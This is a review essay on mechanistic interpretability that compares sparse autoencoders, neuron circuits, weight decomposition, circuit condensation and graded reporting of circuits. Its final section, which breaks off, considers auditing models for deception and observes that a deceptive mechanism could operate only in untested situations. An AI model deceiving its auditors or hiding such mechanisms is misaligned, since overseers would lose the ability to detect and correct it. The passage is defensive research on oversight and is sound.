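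Researchers suspected superposition because many neurons are *polysemantic*: they respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. For instance, two neurons might represent just two concepts, along directions diagonal to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

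### Learned features and their error terms

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

activity = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + ... + constant + error

Here each *v* is a feature's direction and each *f* is how active that feature is. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the vector had numbers. The error, whatever the features fail to reproduce, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They scored the features with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and treated the error terms as components that could also be in the circuit.

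Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. People also rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons.

However, some of the behaviour depended on the error terms. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Counting each error term as one component also makes the circuits look smaller than they are, because a feature's activity is one number but an error term is a vector. Marks and colleagues accept that we can't fairly compare an error term with a neuron.

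They then examined one circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does". To keep the work manageable, they set a high threshold that left 86 components. The circuit suggested a sensible algorithm in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries that information past the clause in between. But its faithfulness was only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the behaviour depended on parts they had left out.

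### Attribution graphs

Anthropic (2025) describes a similar approach in two steps, first finding features and then working out how they interact. Its *attribution graphs* use features from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate what MLP blocks compute. Researchers replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that match the model on a single prompt. This lets them calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. An attribution graph is therefore a graded circuit for one prompt, although researchers usually prune it before reading it.

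There are sources of loss besides pruning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They also note that researchers have to trace each prompt separately, because the general weights between features are too noisy to give clean circuits.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain where this noise may come from. Even perfect features have to affect one another through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. In a stream with 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so a feature that writes 1 would also add or subtract about 0.1 from what an unrelated feature reads. Turner and colleagues call such connections *interference weights*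 if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some join features that never interact on real text. Anthropic had found that many weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Superposition can therefore blur a circuit's boundaries even after researchers have found clean components.

It is also hard to measure how much structure a simplified model has lost. One common measure is how much its predictions differ from the original's. But *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the same difference probably means more lost structure in a more capable model. If someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still get many common predictions roughly right.

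### Single neurons again

Earlier comparisons with features may have made neuron circuits look larger than they need to be. An MLP block expands its input into a wide layer, applies a nonlinear function to each number in that layer separately, and then mixes the results into a shorter output vector. Earlier studies treated the numbers in that output as the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the numbers in the wide layer instead, and their circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They suggest the circuits are smaller because applying the function to each number separately encourages concepts to line up with individual numbers.

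Scoring the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients made the circuits even smaller. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. The circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features and had no error terms.

This result is less striking because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position and considered only MLP neurons, so the attention heads seem to have kept running throughout. The connections were also far less concentrated than the neurons. The top 1,000 neurons have about 500,000 possible edges between them, and it took roughly 100,000 of those edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

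Arora and colleagues also repeated an Anthropic study that used attribution graphs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total logits of the model's top five predictions. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, amplifying or suppressing the group changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capital of a different state. The results support the roles they gave these groups, but don't explain the other 234 neurons.

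### Whether neurons have one job each

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, and instead blames flaws in the network's design and weak research tools. After improvements to the design, almost every neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret.

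Cammarata also reports preliminary work on the language model Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Some jobs look unrelated only because a neuron's role has grown. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity researchers count and what they regard as one job, so even the claim that a neuron does one thing requires a threshold.

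*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

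Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented related concepts. If this is typical, finding readable units won't necessarily give a circuit a boundary, because a long list of individually readable neurons can still have no obvious cutoff.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the average prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. They also found that the model depended more on stronger activations, which suggests that importance declines gradually as activations weaken.

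A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), counted how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token |
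|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

These counts are for predicting text in general, so a circuit for one task could be much smaller. They also depend on the average loss, which rare behaviour hardly affects. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire's work, notes that researchers originally hoped interpretability would help them anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that matter only in such situations could be removed without noticeably raising the loss on ordinary text.

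### Units that recur and units specific to a task

Good units should give similar circuits on different examples of a task and different circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that heads and MLP blocks met only the first condition and neurons met only the second. In the table, a unit counts as recurring if it scored in the top tenth on at least half of a task's examples. The last column shows how much more accuracy fell after ablating a task's own circuit than after ablating another task's.

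| Units | Scoring method | Median share of an example's units that recur | Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task. Removing components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits usually did not hurt performance on that task in particular, except for addition. The shared components may serve a general function in every task, so finding them in two circuits is poor evidence that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks.

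Autoencoder features didn't combine the two advantages either. In Gemma-2-2B, they were about as specific to their tasks as neurons were, but they recurred only slightly more often than neurons did.

The low figure for neurons seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, which worked on new sentences. The study's cutoff may partly explain the difference. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top tenth contains at least 22,900. If 3.9% of those recur, that is still about 900 neurons, enough to include a stable circuit of 200. Most of the other 22,000 could be lower-ranked neurons whose order changes from one example to the next.

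The models and tasks differ between the two studies, so this remains a guess. Neurons also recurred much less than heads and MLP blocks when the researchers took only the top 1%, but the top 1% is still about 2,300 neurons or more. A fairer test would measure how often neurons recur in circuits of 200 neurons. The researchers suggest it may be better to define a circuit as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies from input to input.

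### Splitting up the weights

Researchers use autoencoders and transcoders to look for units in a model's activity. With *parameter decomposition*, they look in the model's weights instead, by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple components. Bushnaq, who helped develop the approach, argues that the features a model uses don't have to form a dictionary for its activity, although using an autoencoder assumes that they do.

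A second network gives each component an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. An importance of 0 means researchers should be able to remove the component without changing the output, and 1 means it has to stay.

These graded values don't measure how much each component contributes. A component that adds 3 to the logit difference and one that adds 0.1 can both have an importance of 1 if the output has to match closely enough for both to matter. Importance values can also hide redundancy. In the toy model with two interchangeable pairs, giving one pair an importance of 1 and the other 0 preserves the output perfectly, and so does swapping those values.

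The second network adds to the cost of the method. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid it by approximating a weight matrix *W* as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On tasks including IOI, these units generally gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders or a version of parameter decomposition did, when the methods reproduced the original model about equally well. Fitting the units also took less than 1% as much data.

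Approximation errors remain and can build up. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small, they trained the remaining nonzero values further to limit these errors. Their method makes circuits smaller, but they still rank the units and keep the top *k*, so they still have to choose a cutoff.

### Training a model with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model in a way meant to make its computation less spread out. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to use many neurons for one concept.

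They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers and trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. However, the circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

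Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a larger average indicates deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but a circuit with few parts can still depend on graded signals. Here the size of the average represents the depth of nesting, so knowing which parts are active isn't enough to predict the answer.

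Circuits in these models still have no natural boundary. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more edges, so its size depends on the accuracy they require. Some concepts also remain spread over several units that have other functions.

The sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The tests suggest that the dense model has a similar record, but not that its circuit is equally small.

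### Concentrating a behaviour in an existing model

*Circuit Condensation* starts with an ordinary model and retrains it to perform one behaviour with fewer edges. The method, which Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, introduced, repeats four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-scoring edges, starting with 30% of them, by giving them their values from a corrupted prompt.
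3. Train a small set of added weights so that the circuit reproduces the original model's predictions.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts other text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models. The condensed circuits had fewer edges than EAP-IG circuits from the original models in 30 of 32 cases, and were 8.1 times smaller on average. They were about 18 times smaller for IOI and for continuing repeated sequences, 5.1 times smaller for subject-verb agreement and 2.7 times smaller for docstrings. The same search without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from retraining the model.

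Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of each. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that worked. A smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model, because the tests covered only subsets of each circuit's own edges.

### Whether the condensed circuit explains the original model

Retraining could concentrate a behaviour that was spread across many components. In the earlier toy model with five heads and 200 small components, retraining could raise each head's contribution from 1.2 to 2 and reduce the small components' to zero. The logit difference would still be 10, but a circuit of the five heads would account for all of it instead of 60%.

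Senthil Kumar offers evidence that condensed circuits describe the original models. The circuits chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of 11 cases, they were also better than an EAP-IG circuit of the same size at predicting which prompts the original would get wrong. A circuit that had only learned the task would not be expected to repeat the original's mistakes. But the condensed circuits were trained to imitate the original's predictions, so some agreement on mistakes is likely even if the computation inside has changed. In the toy model, for example, the original and retrained versions would agree perfectly.

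The overlap between edges is more direct evidence. Circuits that EAP-IG found in the original models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuits' edges, compared with 8% for random sets as large as the EAP-IG circuits. Retraining seems to concentrate behaviour in edges that already mattered, though this doesn't show that those edges produced all of the behaviour before retraining.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It includes all three Name Movers but only five of the eight backups. An EAP-IG circuit of similar accuracy has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit therefore has fewer heads without a known role, but it omits more of the published mechanism.

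Senthil Kumar also changed the signal that marks which name the model should avoid. If the published algorithm is right, this should flip the answer. It flipped the answer on 93% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, but on only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than the original model does, perhaps because other edges in the original can still carry the right answer.

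Another test shows that the concentration is partly a product of training. After condensing IOI, Senthil Kumar searched the retrained model again with every edge available and found a circuit that was a median of 16 times smaller than the original model's. Circuits for the other three behaviours stayed about the same size.

Researchers could measure how much of the original behaviour a condensed circuit explains by ablating its edges in the original model and comparing the fall in logit difference with the fall in the retrained model. In the toy model, ablating the five heads would remove 60% of the logit difference before retraining and all of it afterwards. The gap would indicate how much of the computation retraining had moved.

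## Reporting a circuit with degrees of contribution

After scoring, cutting and testing a circuit, researchers know much more about it than a list of its parts can show. A graded report includes those measurements and accounts for the low-scoring components that a cut would leave out.

### What a graded report contains

A report should give the sign of each edge's score as well as its size. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) ranks edges by the absolute size of their effects, so that circuits include edges that harm performance. Without signs, readers can't tell which edges those are.

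Each score also needs a margin of error, because scores vary with the prompts and the replacement values. Circuit papers seldom give one, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). The variation can be large. In *S3martCirc* (2026), Zheng, He and colleagues used several methods to choose important components in GPT-2, ran each method three times, and removed the chosen components from the model. When they chose components by activation patching, accuracy on the IOI task fell by 71% on average, give or take 26 points. Researchers can estimate the margin for a score by recomputing it on random samples of the prompts. They should also report how much the score varies between prompts, because a head that adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt has the same average as one that adds 10 on a tenth of prompts and nothing on the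 rest.

The tail's total contribution should be measured by ablating the whole tail at once, because its components' separate scores may not add up to that total. Similarly, *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* scores 150 brain areas in patients and treats the "rest of the brain" as one more area, to catch contributions from anything not on the list. In a neural network, it is useful to report separate totals for the components that help and those that hinder, so that they don't cancel out.

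A report should give a circuit's faithfulness at several sizes. Rai and colleagues say that researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, usually at least 80%. Readers can't tell from that figure whether the next hundred edges would add 1% or 15%. CPR and CMD cover many sizes but lose the shape of the curve of faithfulness against size, so the report should include the curve itself.

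The report should also list known backups and interactions, such as pairs of senders that can replace each other. It should state the prompts, the measure of behaviour, the replacement values, the token positions and the scoring method, since the scores depend on all of them.

### One result reported both ways

Suppose a model has 156 components and a logit difference of 4 on some task. Head A adds 2, head B adds 1.5 and head D subtracts 0.5. Head C adds nothing unless B is missing, in which case it adds 1.2. The other 152 components are weak and together add 1.

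A hard report might say that heads A and B form the circuit and preserve 88% of the logit difference when researchers ablate everything else. A graded report of the same result would look more like this:

| Part of the model | Fall in logit difference when ablated | 95% interval | Known interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 | None found |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | C makes up for 1.2 of the 1.5 that B adds |
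| Head C | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Adds 1.2 if B is missing |
| Head D | −0.5 | −0.6 to −0.4 | None found |
| 100 weak components that help | 1.6 in total | 1.3 to 1.9 | Not tested |
| 52 weak components that hinder | −0.6 in total | −0.8 to −0.4 | Not tested |

The circuit report would also list faithfulness as 50% with head A alone, 88% with heads A and B, 75% with all four heads, and 100% with the whole model. It might also include the method behind these scores, which was to test 1,000 prompts built from 20 templates and replace ablated activations with their averages over similar prompts.

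| Question | Hard report | Graded report |
|---|---|---|
| Can a short list reproduce most of the behaviour? | Yes, two heads keep 88% | The same |
| Does anything work against the right answer? | No answer | Yes, D and 52 weak components |
| What happens if someone disables B? | The circuit loses 1.5 | The model loses 0.3 |
| How much is missing from the list? | A net 0.5 | 1.6 that helps and 1.1 that hinders |
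| What does head A compute? | No answer | No answer |

The hard report is misleading about B because C is missing from the circuit. It also makes the remainder look smaller than it is, since most of the omitted contributions cancel out. Adding D would make the circuit a better description of the model but lower its faithfulness from 88% to 75%. A researcher who has to reach 80% therefore has a reason to leave D out.

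### Sun's soft circuits

Sun uses graded circuits to ask whether a model handles different versions of a task in the same way. Sun estimates each edge's degree of contribution with EAP-IG and compares two circuits by *Spearman's rank correlation*, which depends only on the order of the edges.

Let *K* be that correlation, and let *c*ₛ be the soft circuit for a subtask *s*, such as adding two three-digit numbers. A model is *ε-circuit stable* on a task if

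lowest value, over the chosen ways of dividing up the task, of [ average *K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₜ) over random pairs of subtasks *s* and *t* ] > *ε*

Two subtasks have *α-equivalent* circuits if their own correlation is at least *α*.

Sun's main experiment concerns addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 79,000 edges. Each number has between one and eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks and 64 soft circuits. With *α* set to 0.6, the subtasks fall into roughly five families:

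- both numbers have the same number of digits
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

Sun then measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. A model that has learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* should be equally accurate in either order. Gemma-2-2B was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The two orders belong to different families. Accuracy also fell steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a seven-digit number to a six-digit one.

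Within two of the families, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer, and an exponential curve fitted the decline with an *R*² above 0.99. A close fit was easier to get because the curve has three adjustable parameters and each family has only about eight subtasks. Sun suggests that unstable circuits may cause the uneven accuracy. The experiment shows that the pattern of instability matches the pattern of accuracy, but it doesn't test whether changing the circuits changes accuracy.

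Different circuits are sometimes appropriate. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small language model, on logical expressions. When an expression contained only "not", "True" and "False", extra parentheses should have made no difference, but the model used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the order of evaluation, so it was appropriate that the circuits differed. Accuracy was also more stable.

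### Where the threshold comes back

Sun's soft circuits have no cut-off, but grouping them into families requires a threshold, *α*. At *α* = 0.4, all 64 addition subtasks form one family. As *α* approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. About 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so the count rises fastest just above the value that gives five families. Sun points out that several families persist over a range of thresholds and also appear as clusters in a two-dimensional map of the circuits that doesn't use *α*. This is some evidence for the groups, though the mapping method, t-SNE, can produce clusters in data that has none.

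The word "equivalent" is also misleading, because two circuits can each correlate at 0.6 with a third while correlating at only −0.28 with each other. A chain of similar circuits can therefore connect two that have little in common. Sun makes another cut to inspect the circuits directly, keeping only the top 200 components of each.

The problem with rank correlation is that it depends mostly on the order of the many low-scoring edges, which small errors can easily change. If two circuits had the same top 200 edges in the same order but the other 78,800 in random order, their correlation would be less than 0.01. If they differed only in the order of the top 200, it would be almost exactly 1. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores, whereas a correlation between the scores themselves would give large contributions more weight.

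Sun's measure also doesn't show whether an edge helps or hinders the behaviour. It is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which rises when either kind of edge is ablated. Sun also accepts that two different soft circuits can carry out the same algorithm, as the circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task seem to. A low correlation between two circuits is therefore a reason to test whether they transfer, but it can't replace that test.

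### Graded lesions in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. Some use *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*, which estimates each region's Shapley value from the effects of damage to many different combinations of regions.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested the method on a network of 19 neurons that plays the video game Space Invaders. They first disabled its neurons and connections one at a time. The most damaging single cut was to a connection from neuron 0 to itself. But removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

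The Shapley values helped explain why. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. If only the self-connection is cut, the neuron becomes so active that the player freezes. If the exciting input is cut too, the neuron stays quiet and the player recovers. The input's connection to neuron 0 had a large negative Shapley value, although cutting it alone had almost no effect.

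Fakhar and Hilgetag say that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes but doesn't reveal what the element computes. They had to examine the activity of a few high-scoring elements to find the mechanism. To show which pairs of connections interact, they kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the average. They call this threshold arbitrary and say it directly affects how many reversals of this kind they find.

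In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 small subnetworks called experts. They scored the experts on arithmetic, then removed some of them and tested the model on school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 weakest experts lowered accuracy by 14 points, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

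A hard circuit that left out those 70 experts would lose 14 points, which is small for so many experts but still a loss. The scores also aren't always enough to decide what to remove. Removing the weakest expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the weakest five lowered it by 4 points.

### Which parts belong to a mechanism

Philosophers of science have also written about where a mechanism ends. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between them.

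Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while the whole building takes days. Once a room has evened out, one temperature describes the whole room. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently, and over long periods the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures.

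This supports reporting a circuit along with a single total for the rest of the model, provided that the rest acts as an aggregate. The comparison is limited because Simon's result concerns systems that settle over time, while a language model runs through its layers once for each token. Simon also noted that how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how accurate an approximation we demand. Some parts may also interact strongly with everything, as consumption does in Simon's example of an economy. The MLP blocks that appear in circuits for many unrelated tasks may be another example.

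Interaction strength alone doesn't determine which parts belong to a mechanism. Kaiser argues in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that a criterion based on interaction strength needs a threshold, which will depend on what researchers want to know, and that it can't exclude background conditions. In an example from *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, a car's windscreen wipers are part of the car but, unlike its engine, aren't part of the mechanism that makes it accelerate.

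Under the philosopher Carl Craver's test of *mutual manipulability*, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. Most circuit methods check only whether ablating a component changes the output. To check the other direction, researchers could give the model prompts that don't call for the behaviour and see whether the component's activity changes. The neurons that Yavuz found for capital cities would probably fail this check, because their activity barely varied with the question.

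Critics argue that Craver's test misapplies a theory of causation to the relation between a whole and its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, respond with a revised account in which a relevant part lies on a causal path between the mechanism's input and its output. For a language model, this account would exclude components that don't respond to the relevant part of the prompt, but not those that respond and have a tiny effect on the output.

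Those components are a problem for another of Craver's requirements, quoted by Baumgartner and Casini (2025), that good explanations of this kind describe "all and only" the relevant parts. If nearly every component has some effect on a behaviour, a description of all the relevant parts covers nearly the whole model. Kaiser describes a realist reply, that a mechanism has a definite boundary once researchers specify exactly what they want to explain. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues fixed a behaviour, a measure and a set of prompts, and still found no gap in the scores of heads and neurons.

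### Whether belonging has degrees

Haueis (2013), in *Vagueness and Mechanistic Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that mechanisms in the brain have borderline parts. Some neurons can be clearly relevant to a mechanism and others clearly irrelevant, but because every neuron has at least a weak causal connection to every other, we can move from one group to the other in steps too small to justify a boundary at any of them. Statistical tests don't solve this problem, because the hypothesis of no effect is never strictly true in such a system. Similarly, enough prompts would make almost any edge in a language model statistically significant.

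Haueis doesn't think numerical degrees solve the problem. Knowing that someone fits a diagnosis to degree 0.47 or 0.53 doesn't help a psychiatrist decide whether to treat them. Adding a class of borderline cases doesn't help much either, because it needs two cut-offs instead of one.

This objection applies to degrees of *membership*, which are different from degrees of contribution. Other researchers can check whether a head contributes 0.47 to the logit difference by ablating it, but they have no similar test for whether it is 47% inside a circuit. Zheng and colleagues' method gives each component degrees of membership, in the form of probabilities that it is unimportant, passes information along or transforms information.

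Turning such probabilities into a yes or no requires another rule. Suppose a component has a 0.4 probability of being "unimportant" and a 0.3 probability for each of its two useful roles. Zheng and colleagues select a component if its two useful roles together are more probable than "unimportant", so they would select this one (0.6 against 0.4). When they evaluate the circuit, however, they use the most probable label, which here is "unimportant". Their training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so such cases may be rare.

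Haueis also points out that the right threshold depends on what it is used for. Researchers who map brain activity try to avoid false positives, while surgeons accept more false positives to avoid cutting into something important. If a paper reports graded contributions, readers can choose their own threshold instead of having to accept the one used to define a discrete circuit.

### The case for a hard cut

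A diagram of 12 units and 9 edges is small enough to read and can show how a model closes a quotation mark. No one could get the same understanding from 79,000 scores. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes causal-mechanistic explanation as "explaining why by explaining how". Scores alone show how much each part matters, but not how the parts produce the behavior.

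Reporting a hard circuit also means predicting that the listed parts are enough and the others are dispensable. This prediction is risky because one experiment can refute it. A defender of a graded account can more easily blame a failed prediction on an interaction that nobody had measured. That defence is weaker if the report gives intervals and lists the interactions in advance. In the earlier example, the prediction in the graded report is that disabling B will cause a drop of between 0.2 and 0.4, which is at least as risky as any prediction in the hard report.

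Researchers can also test every subset of edges in a small circuit. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which would take about 14 minutes to test at ten per second. With 30 edges, it would take more than three years. Senthil Kumar's circuits are small enough to have this advantage, although they come from retrained models.

### The case for grades

With a graded report, researchers don't have to justify an arbitrary cutoff or omit the components below it. Comparisons between circuits are also fairer. Suppose 20 edges are scored on two sets of prompts. On the first set, ten score 0.51 and ten score 0.49, and on the second set the two groups swap scores. A cutoff of 0.5 produces two circuits of ten edges with no overlap, although each edge's score changes by only 0.02.

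Graded scores can still mislead researchers who treat one score per component as a complete description of the circuit. A table of thousands of scores may also describe a model accurately without helping anyone understand it.

Researchers can publish all the scores in a data file, along with a short list of parts chosen for close study. If they describe the list as a selection, they need a good reason for studying those parts, but they don't have to claim that the mechanism includes no others.

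| Situation | Effect of a cut |
|---|---|
| There is a wide gap in the scores, and ablating everything below it together does little | Harmless |
| Every reasonable threshold leads to the same conclusion | Harmless for that conclusion |
| Researchers are choosing which parts to study first | Harmless if they don't call the rest irrelevant |
| Many weak components push in the same direction | Misleads about how much the list explains |
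| Omitted components help and hinder by similar amounts | Makes the circuit look more complete than it is |
| Someone plans to edit or disable a part that has a backup below the cut | Misleads about what will happen |
| Many scores lie close to the threshold in two circuits under comparison | Exaggerates the difference between them |

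## Auditing a model for deception or dangerous capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators audit a model to find out whether it deceives people, pursues unintended aims, or could help someone do serious harm. Most audit evidence comes from observing the model's behaviour. Researchers hope to add evidence about its internal workings, because a model could pass every behavioural test and still contain a mechanism that operates only in situations the tests didn't cover.

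How much damage an in-or-out decision does to an audit depends on what the auditor wants to achieve.

| Aim | What a hard circuit supports | What graded scores add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a mechanism is present | These parts can produce the behaviour on these prompts | The share of the behaviour that they account for | A behaviour to measure, if the model never misbehaves during the audit |
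| Show that a mechanism is absent | Very little, because it says nothing about the parts left out | An estimate of what the tail could do | Evidence about untested inputs |
| Remove a mechanism | A list of parts to delete | Backups and weak parts that could keep the behaviour going | Evidence that the knowledge has left the weights |
| Watch a mechanism in use | A few signals to monitor | A total that includes weak signals | A justified alarm level |

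### Showing that a mechanism is present

Auditors need only one good circuit to show that a mechanism exists. Suppose they find 20 components that make a model give false answers about its own actions, and changing those components reliably makes the answers true. They have then found a mechanism behind the false answers, even if the circuit omits many components with small effects or another circuit would pass the same tests.

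The circuit has to operate in the intact model. A test that zeroes everything outside the circuit can find a mechanism the model doesn't use, as probably happened with the three-edge IOI circuit. Auditors can guard against this by changing the suspect components while the rest of the model runs normally.

A bigger obstacle is that every scoring method needs a behaviour to measure. For IOI, researchers had thousands of prompts with a known right answer and a matched wrong one. To find a circuit for deception, they would need prompts on which the model deceives, similar prompts on which it doesn't, and a number that separates the two. If the model deceives only in situations that nobody has thought to test, they have nothing to score. Circuits are therefore better suited to explaining misbehaviour that someone has already seen than to discovering it.

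### Whether two auditors would describe the same mechanism

Auditors usually want to locate a mechanism as well as show that it exists, and the law may require a description of the system. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

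*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuits could supply such descriptions. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion. The test used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven choices an analyst must make: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work.

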